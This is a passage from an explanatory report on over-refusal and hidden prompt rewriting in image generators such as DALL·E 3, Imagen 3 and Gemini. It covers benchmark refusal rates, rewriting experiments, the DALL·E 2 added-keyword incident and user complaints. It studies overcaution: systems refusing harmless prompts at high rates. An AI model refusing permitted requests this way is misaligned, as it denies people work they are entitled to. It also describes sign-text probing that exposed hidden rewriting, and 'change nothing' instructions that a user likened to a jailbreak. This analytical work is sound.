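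The judges also voted that some pictures from harmless prompts were harmful. These made up 5% to 11% of results, depending on the system, and were most common for copyright. With FLUX1.1 Pro, 24.5% of the harmless copyright prompts led to such a picture.

In the illegal activities category, two systems refused harmless prompts more often than harmful ones. The web version of DALL·E 3 refused 74% of the harmless prompts and 67% of the harmful ones, while FLUX1.1 Pro refused 72.5% and 58.4%, respectively. The researchers suspect a serious flaw in the systems' safeguards, but the selection of prompts may explain part of the difference. Chameleon had refused every harmless prompt in this category all eight times it was tested, whereas the harmful versions didn't have to pass any such test.

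### DALL·E 3 through the interface and on the web

The two versions of DALL·E 3 differed most on the privacy of individuals. For harmless prompts in this category, the programming interface refused 7.5% and the web version refused 88%. The gap was much smaller or almost absent in other categories:

| Harmless prompts related to | Programming interface | Web version |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy of individuals | 7.5% | 88% |
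| Public information | 22% | 91% |
| Copyright | 5.5% | 47% |
| Unethical or unsafe acts | 20% | 57% |
| Illegal activities | 42.5% | 74% |
| Violence | 15% | 34% |
| Discrimination | 11% | 28% |
| Sexual content | 34% | 36.5% |
| Self-harm | 9% | 10% |

Rewriting may not explain the low figure. The interface could have rewritten a worrying prompt into a clearer one before checking it, but Cheng and colleagues had put a request in front of their prompts telling DALL·E 3 to use them as they were. A similar request often failed in the experiment by Jahani and colleagues, so some rewriting probably took place in OVERT too. Cheng and colleagues don't report how often it happened or whether it was more common in one version than in the other.

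The web version also included a chat model that could refuse requests by itself. The Berkeley researchers speculate that OpenAI used the same filters in both versions but applied a stricter policy on the web, where the public is broader. The pattern in the table fits this explanation. Refusals on the web rose mainly for personal details, public information and copyright, which suggests rules about particular topics. If the web version were just more cautious overall, refusals should also have risen for self-harm and sexual content.

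The smaller web sample can't explain the 80-point gap, because a rate of 88% from 100 prompts has a margin of error of six or seven percentage points. The researchers recognised refusals by keywords in the reply on the web and by error messages in the interface. This difference may have contributed to the gap, but probably not much.

On the privacy of individuals, the web version refused 93% of the harmful prompts and 88% of the harmless ones, so it hardly distinguished between them. The programming interface refused 55% of the harmful prompts and 7.5% of the harmless ones. It let more harmful requests through, but its decisions depended much more on what the prompt asked for.

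### Rewriting as a cure for over-refusal

Cheng and colleagues tested rewriting directly in another experiment. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite harmless prompts from two categories, and sent the rewrites to three of the systems. They told Gemini to make each prompt safer while keeping its original meaning and, if possible, its sensitive words. They then judged by hand whether each rewrite had kept the meaning.

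| Category | Meaning kept | System | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 66.2% | Imagen 3 | 68.0% | 50.5% |
| | | DALL·E 3, web | 36.5% | 7.0% |
| | | FLUX1.1 Pro | 62.0% | 41.9% |
| Illegal activities | 44.0% | Imagen 3 | 48.0% | 2.0% |
| | | DALL·E 3, web | 74.0% | 3.0% |
| | | FLUX1.1 Pro | 72.5% | 46.0% |

Refusals fell in all six cases and almost disappeared in two. But a third of the rewrites about sexual content and more than half of those about illegal activities lost the original meaning. Rewrites that spelled out the harmless context usually kept the meaning, while those that replaced sensitive words with neutral ones often didn't. The researchers conclude that rewriting has limited value, partly because the refusal rates of Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro remained above 40%. FLUX1.1 Pro's rate did remain above 40% in both categories, but Imagen 3's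 did so only for sexual content.

What users would care about is how many prompts were both accepted and still asked for the right thing. The study doesn't report this number, but its figures set limits. If a system accepts a share $a$ of the rewritten prompts and a share $f$ have kept their meaning, the share $b$ with both properties must satisfy

$$\max(0,\; a + f - 1) \;\leq\; b \;\leq\; \min(a, f)$$

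The lower limit applies when the losses of meaning and the refusals overlap as little as possible, and the upper limit when they overlap as much as possible. Before rewriting, every accepted prompt still had its own meaning, so the plain acceptance rate is the right comparison:

| Category and system | Accepted before rewriting | Accepted after rewriting, with the meaning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, Imagen 3 | 32.0% | 15.7–49.5% |
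| Sexual content, DALL·E 3 web | 63.5% | 59.2–66.2% |
| Sexual content, FLUX1.1 Pro | 38.0% | 24.3–58.1% |
| Illegal activities, Imagen 3 | 52.0% | 42.0–44.0% |
| Illegal activities, DALL·E 3 web | 26.0% | 41.0–44.0% |
| Illegal activities, FLUX1.1 Pro | 27.5% | 0–44.0% |

Prompt rewriting clearly helped only the web version of DALL·E 3, and only for illegal activities. With Imagen 3, refusals in the same category fell from 48% to 2%, but fewer users would have received what they wanted because rewriting spoiled many prompts that Imagen 3 would have accepted unchanged. For the other four combinations of generator and category, rewriting could have either helped or hurt. These conclusions assume that the researchers judged the same prompts that they sent to the generators.

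Conditional rewriting would avoid the loss with Imagen 3, since it would rewrite only the prompts outside the 52% that were accepted. If 44% of those rewrites kept their meaning and nearly all passed the filter, about a fifth of all prompts would produce a correct picture instead of a refusal, and somewhat more than a fifth would produce a picture of something else.

The experiment used only harmless prompts. A rewriter that gets harmless prompts past a filter may do the same for harmful ones, but the experiment does not show how many of those would then have produced a harmful picture. It also placed an extra rewriter in front of commercial systems, so it did not measure the rewriters that Google or OpenAI had built in.

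### Tests of newer generators

By 2026, over-refusal varied widely between the leading commercial systems. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), which studies stereotypes in generated pictures, found that Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of its requests. The share was 44.0% for prompts about race, 29.9% for religion and 19.0% for professions. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned no image for 18 requests (0.3%).

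Some of the prompts that Nano Banana 2 refused were neutral. One was "Bangladesh's social environment toward women", for which the generator returned nothing with any of three random seeds. But the phrase doesn't clearly ask for a picture. In the interactive version, Nano Banana 2 answered prompts about race and religion with text, so it may sometimes have treated them as questions rather than forbidden requests. An outside tester can't easily tell which happened when no picture appears. The refusals also distort the benchmark's main result, because the average bias score for Nano Banana 2 leaves out many prompts for which the other generators had to produce something.

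*The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), a test of AI tools for designing interactive stories, reports an over-refusal by GPT Image 2, which declined to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital. With some models in the benchmark, a refused task succeeded when the researchers tried again, which is consistent with the decision being partly random. These are a handful of cases from a test of creative work, so they can't be used to estimate a rate of over-refusal.

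The same generators rarely refused a different kind of harmful request. *FVH-Bench* (2026) covers pictures that don't look violent or sexual but that someone could use to cause harm. Its eleven generators refused an average of 2.45% of the requests. GPT Image 2 followed the prompts most closely, and 94.62% of its assessed pictures scored above 4 for how fully they achieved the harmful aim. A rewriter that makes a generator follow instructions better could therefore increase harm if no filter detects the purpose of the request, though the benchmark doesn't test this.

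Tests of older systems show how much a prompt's wording affects refusals. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026) breaks down refusals by the type of protected subject, such as superheroes, logos or celebrities, and by whether the prompt names the subject or describes it. OpenAI's GPT Image 1 refused none of the prompts for some combinations of subject and wording, and 40% for another. The refusal rate for Amazon's Titan Image G2 ranged from 4% to 66%. A single refusal rate for intellectual property would depend mostly on which combinations the testers included.

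### What hidden stages conceal

*UniSAFE* (2026) goes further than most tests in distinguishing kinds of refusal, separating cases where the system returns an error or nothing from those where the model declines in words. GPT-5 produced a harmful result less often than Gemini 2.5 in every task, mostly because it refused more. A reader who saw only a safety score might have thought GPT-5 was better at turning risky requests into harmless pictures.

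Even this distinction doesn't identify the stage that made the decision. Suppose a tester observes that a system refuses 30% of harmless prompts. One filter may have blocked all of them, or three filters with independent errors may each have blocked about 11%, since

$$1 - (1 - 0.112)^3 \approx 0.30$$

If only one filter is faulty, the developer might just need to set a better threshold. If three are faulty, repairing any one would still leave about 21% of harmless prompts refused. The tester can't tell these cases apart without knowing where each request stopped.

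Safe pictures are hard to interpret, as in OpenAI's own tests, because the generator may have failed to draw what a harmful prompt described. *OVERT* offers a rough baseline for such failures. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, tested with only an image filter behind it, accepted 97% of the harmful prompts, and about 17% of those accepted prompts produced a picture that the judges considered harmless. For DALL·E 3, the share was 24% through the programming interface and 26% on the web.

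Any rewriting that remained despite the researchers' request might explain the difference of seven to nine points. Milder prompts might also explain it, since DALL·E 3 refused most of the harmful prompts and the ones it accepted were probably milder. But FLUX1.1 Pro and Imagen 3 refused about half, and their shares were about 17%, the same as Stable Diffusion's, so milder prompts may not fully explain the difference.

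Tests from different dates are hard to combine because the systems change. Pladet found in 2024 that DALL·E 3's API refused 45% of English violent prompts, and Cheng and colleagues found in 2025 that it refused 53.5% of theirs. Pladet left rewriting on, while the later study tried to prevent it, so Pladet's lower refusal rate may mean that softened prompts passed the filter more easily. Different prompts or a change to the filters, like the one that affected the experiment by Jahani and colleagues, could equally explain the gap.

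The drop from 51.7% for DALL·E 3's web version in *OVERT* to 0.3% for GPT Image 2 in *IMPLICIT-Bench* also doesn't establish that OpenAI has reduced over-refusal, because *OVERT* used prompts that another model had refused, while *IMPLICIT-Bench* used prompts chosen to reveal stereotypes. Testing for a reduction would require running the *OVERT* prompts on GPT Image 2, through both the API and ChatGPT, and repeating each one enough times to distinguish consistent refusals from chance ones.

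## Incidents and user reports

None of the outside tests isolated the effect of rewriting. In July 2022, however, DALL·E 2 users found a simple way to show that their prompts were being rewritten, and OpenAI confirmed it. Later cases are less clear. Google never said whether rewriting caused the pictures that led it to suspend Gemini's images of people in 2024, and users who blame a rewriter for a refusal usually can't see the rewritten prompt.

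### The words added by DALL·E 2

In *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, published on 18 July 2022, OpenAI announced a technique for generating pictures of people. It was applied "at the system level" when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". OpenAI said it wanted the pictures to reflect the diversity of the world's population more accurately. In its internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique. OpenAI didn't give the starting rate, but it can't have been above one in twelve, because 12 times any higher rate would exceed 100%.

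The announcement didn't explain how the technique worked. Users worked it out by writing prompts that asked for a sign but stopped before giving its text. If a hidden step adds a word to the end of such a prompt, the generator may draw that word on the sign. According to New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022), Richard Zhang of Adobe Research tried "a person holding a sign that says" and got a Black woman holding a sign that read "BLACK". A similar request for pixel art produced a woman with a sign that read "FEMALE". Jamie Simon of the University of California, Berkeley, told the magazine that generated images rarely contain coherent text unless it is in the prompt.

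*A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) describes the same kind of test by Andy Baio, who posted his results on the day of OpenAI's announcement. The signs in his images included the words "woman", "Asian" and "Africa", and he concluded that OpenAI was adding keywords to some prompts but not all. The test can't show how many prompts were changed, because a blank or garbled sign could mean either that the system added nothing or that the generator failed to write the added word.

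An OpenAI spokesperson then told New Scientist that the system modified "underspecified" prompts by adding a race and gender "with weights based on the world's population". This confirmed the rewriting, but the list of added words and their position in the prompt are still inferred from the signs. Baio's prompt, as Offert and Phan give it, was "a sign that spells", which mentions no person. If that was the whole prompt, the system added words in more cases than OpenAI had described. New Scientist asked for access to run its own tests, and OpenAI declined.

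Critics objected that OpenAI had left the generator unchanged. Offert and Phan wrote that the technique "did not fix the model but the user". Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder called it a "band-aid" in The Daily Beast's *Image generators like DALL-E are mimicking our worst biases*, though she accepted that it made the results less biased.

### Gemini's images of people

Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot in early February 2024, using Imagen 2. Within three weeks, users were sharing pictures that didn't fit their prompts. *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (The Washington Post, 2024) describes a widely shared post that appeared to show four results for a portrait of an American Founding Father: a Native American man in a traditional headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another darker-skinned man. Other users asked for a German soldier from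 1943 or a medieval British king and got similarly historically unlikely results.

On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, gave the company's explanation the next day. Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, described two separate faults:

- Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, and this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range".
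- The model had become much more cautious than Google intended. It refused some harmless prompts because it misread them as sensitive.

Raghavan didn't mention rewriting in connection with either fault. "Tuning" could mean an instruction to a rewriter, further training of the generator or some other adjustment.

Journalists and outside experts cautiously linked the unwanted diversity to prompt rewriting. Ars Technica's *Google's hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) presents the rewriting as fact in its headline, but its text says only that Gemini "seems to" insert terms such as "South Asian" into prompts. Part of the evidence was a user on X who claimed to have persuaded Gemini to describe the process. A chatbot can invent an account of its own instructions, and a single conversation is weaker evidence than The Decoder had for DALL·E 3's instructions.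 Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* also attributes the problem to Gemini's reworking of requests for Imagen 2, but notes that Google hadn't confirmed this.

Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, gave The Washington Post two possible causes. Google might have been adding ethnic terms to prompts or ranking the finished pictures by skin tone. In her example of ranking, the system generates ten pictures, puts those with darker-skinned people first and displays the top four.

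Ranking would have trouble producing the Founding Fathers in the viral post. All four displayed pictures can show darker-skinned men only if at least four of the ten do. If the generator draws such a man with probability $q$ each time, independently, the chance of this is

$$\sum_{k=4}^{10} \binom{10}{k} q^k (1-q)^{10-k}$$

This is about 1% for $q = 0.1$ and 12% for $q = 0.2$. Ranking is therefore a good explanation only if Imagen 2 already drew non-white Founding Fathers fairly often, or if the person who posted the pictures had picked an unusual set. The headdress also suggests that a word was added to the prompt, because sorting by skin tone wouldn't add a headdress. But further training of the generator could have had the same effect. Rewriting is probably the best explanation of the unwanted diversity, but this is an inference.

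A rule like the one OpenAI announced in 2022 would fail in this way if a system applied it literally. "A Founding Father" states neither race nor gender, so the system would treat it like "a firefighter", even though the Founding Fathers were white men. Ars Technica suggested that Google could tell the system not to add diversity to historical subjects. Gemini's product lead, Jack Krawczyk, promised more tuning for historical prompts while keeping the variety for open-ended ones, such as a person walking a dog.

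It isn't always obvious whether an image contradicts its prompt. The Washington Post pointed out that archaeologists have found evidence of Black people in Viking-era Britain, and that several of the cardinals then considered possible popes were Black men from Africa. The Catholic Church bars women from the papacy, so a female pope contradicts the prompt but a Black pope doesn't.

Raghavan attributed the refusals to the model's judgement of the prompt, and The Washington Post and Ars Technica discuss rewriting only as a cause of the unwanted diversity. A rewriter could also cause refusals if it added an ethnic term that a filter then treated as sensitive, but Google did not suggest that this happened. If the two faults had separate causes, switching off the additions would have corrected the images of the Founding Fathers but not stopped the refusals.

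Meta's image generator, Imagine, faced criticism similar to Google's over its pictures of the Founding Fathers, according to Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation*. Ars Technica had tested Imagine in December 2023 and thought it too was adding diversity to prompts.

### Refusals that users blame on rewriting

Refusals caused by a rewriter are harder to identify than Gemini's added attributes, which were visible in the pictures, because the user gets no picture and often no rewritten prompt. One participant in *Worried about being banned* reported that "cross-stitch giraffe" failed every time, while "2d embroidered giraffe design" worked. Another got a refusal for "a hand holding an egg" but not for a longer description of the same thing. Either rewriting or a list of blocked words might explain these cases, and another participant suspected a word list in the giraffe case.

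Soon after OpenAI opened DALL·E 3 to developers, a Japanese user complained in *Concerns Over Stringent Content Policy Blocks in DALL-E 3 API* that the system blocked harmless prompts in Japanese but accepted them in English. An OpenAI employee who worked on DALL·E 3 confirmed that non-English prompts were sometimes triggering the filter incorrectly, advised users to translate their prompts first, and later announced a fix.

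The employee didn't say what had gone wrong. DALL·E 3's rewriter translated prompts into English, so a filter that received only the rewritten prompt would have received English whether the user wrote in Japanese or English. Either some check was applied to the Japanese original, or the rewriter's translation contained something that the user's own translation didn't. Villa and colleagues' evidence that DALL·E 3 checked prompts after rewriting fits the second explanation better, but doesn't rule out an additional, earlier check.

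In *Content_policy_violation in DALL-E 3 API for peaceful prompt*, users tried to find the cause of a refusal by experiment. The blocked prompt described a sunny market that illustrated libertarianism, with a mural of the philosopher John Locke and the economist Friedrich Hayek. One reply blamed OpenAI's rules on real people and politics. Another participant doubted this and sent several variants:

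| Text sent | Result | What the rewriter did |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | Blocked | Not shown |
| Only the mural of the two men, with a request to change nothing | Accepted | Not shown |
| Only the first sentence, about the market and libertarianism | Accepted | Added a statue and vendors of five ethnic groups |
| Full prompt, with a request to change nothing | Accepted | Added ethnicities and replaced the two names with "two historical figures" |

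The participant concluded that something in the rewriter's output for the blocked request had probably triggered the filter. The tests make it unlikely that either the names or the political theme triggered it alone. But the combination still might have, and another user saw refusals when combining them. The accepted version of the full prompt no longer contained the names, so its success fits that explanation too.

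Nobody in the discussion reported trying the simplest test, which is to resend the full prompt unchanged several times. The rewriter would have produced a different text each time, and one might have passed without any special request. No participant spoke for OpenAI.

Users can't always tell why a request was blocked, even when they can see the rewritten prompt. In *Does no one care about these absurd content restriction policies?*, CodeKidz (2024) posted an error from Microsoft's Azure that included the rewritten prompt: "A basic stick figure that resembles the supplied sketch." The filter rated this as safe for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, yet the service blocked the request. According to Microsoft, a refusal should indicate the category that caused it. CodeKidz believed the block was a bug but didn't post the original prompt, so the cause could also have been something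 in that prompt or a check outside those four categories.

The blocked picture of Athena also has another possible explanation, although Azure's error message pointed to the revised prompt. The scene included Alexander the Great, and the volunteer moderator who answered VK suggested that the policy on famous people or copyrighted images caused the block. ChatGPT had drawn a picture from the same prompt, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because ChatGPT would have rewritten the prompt separately and may have applied different rules.

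Reports about newer generators can be just as ambiguous. In 2025 a developer wrote in *Dall-e-3 content_policy_violation* that DALL·E 3 was blocking gentle school scenes that its successor, gpt-image-1, accepted. In the sample prompt, a child clutches another's sleeve beside a row of cubbies. The two generators differed in both their filters and their handling of prompts, and the developer didn't connect the refusals with rewriting.

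### Asking the rewriter to change nothing

Some developers tried to avoid these problems by asking the rewriter to leave their prompts alone. An earlier version of Microsoft's documentation, *What is prompt transformation?*, recommended this. It gave developers a sentence to add when they wanted less enrichment and encouraged them to compare results with and without it.

In *Dalle-3 is unusable via API*, one user found that such a sentence usually worked, although the rewriter still changed some prompts. For another user, it didn't work at all. Jahani and colleagues had the same difficulty in their experiment.

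A request of this kind could also look like an attack, since it tells a language model to set aside its usual instructions. One participant in *Worried about being banned* called it a "jailbreak", a term for a prompt meant to get around a model's rules. Users in these discussions complained that the rewriter ignored the request, but none reported that a service had blocked a prompt because of it.

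### Why incidents don't give a rate

An incident is enough to show that a failure can happen. How often it happens is much harder to infer, because the number of public reports depends on three unknowns. If a service handles $N$ requests, a share $f$ of them fails in some way, and users publish a share $s$ of the failures, the expected number of reports is

$$N \times f \times s$$

The number of complaints alone doesn't show how common a failure is. If a service receives 100 complaints after ten million requests, the failure might affect one request in a thousand, with one in a hundred affected users complaining, or one request in ten, with one in ten thousand complaining. The failure is a hundred times more common in the second case.

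The share $s$ also differs between kinds of failure. Users are more likely to post a striking picture, such as one of a Black Founding Father, than one missing a detail that was lost in rewriting, and someone who deliberately obtained a forbidden picture has little reason to report it. After news coverage made Gemini's pictures famous, many people presumably typed in historical prompts to see what would happen, which would have raised both the share of requests that failed and the share that users posted.

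The Washington Post said it was unclear how widespread Gemini's problem was. Before the suspension, a Post reporter had asked Gemini for pictures of six kinds of people, including an engineer, a teacher and a gay couple, and it had drawn white people for them. This contradicts the claim that Gemini wouldn't draw white people, but it is little evidence about historical prompts, which weren't on the reporter's list.

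A single case can be hard to confirm. One user in *Concerns Over Stringent Content Policy Blocks in DALL-E 3 API* described a refusal to draw a person holding a sign that read "NO !". Another participant tried a similar prompt and got the picture, but the first user had already deleted the failed attempt, so nobody could rerun the original prompt.

In October 2023, Microsoft's Bing Image Creator, which had recently moved to DALL·E 3, was blocking harmless prompts. Mikhail Parakhin of Microsoft replied to one complaint that this was "weird" and that he was checking. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Bing Image Creator Users Receive Content Warning For Harmless Prompts*, the service also blocked pictures from its "surprise me" button, which generates random images. The article repeats an estimate from The Indian Express that this happened about 30% of the time, which users could have checked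 by pressing the button a hundred times and counting the blocks. Users of the button don't write a prompt, so their wording couldn't have caused these blocks, but the article doesn't link them to a rewriter.
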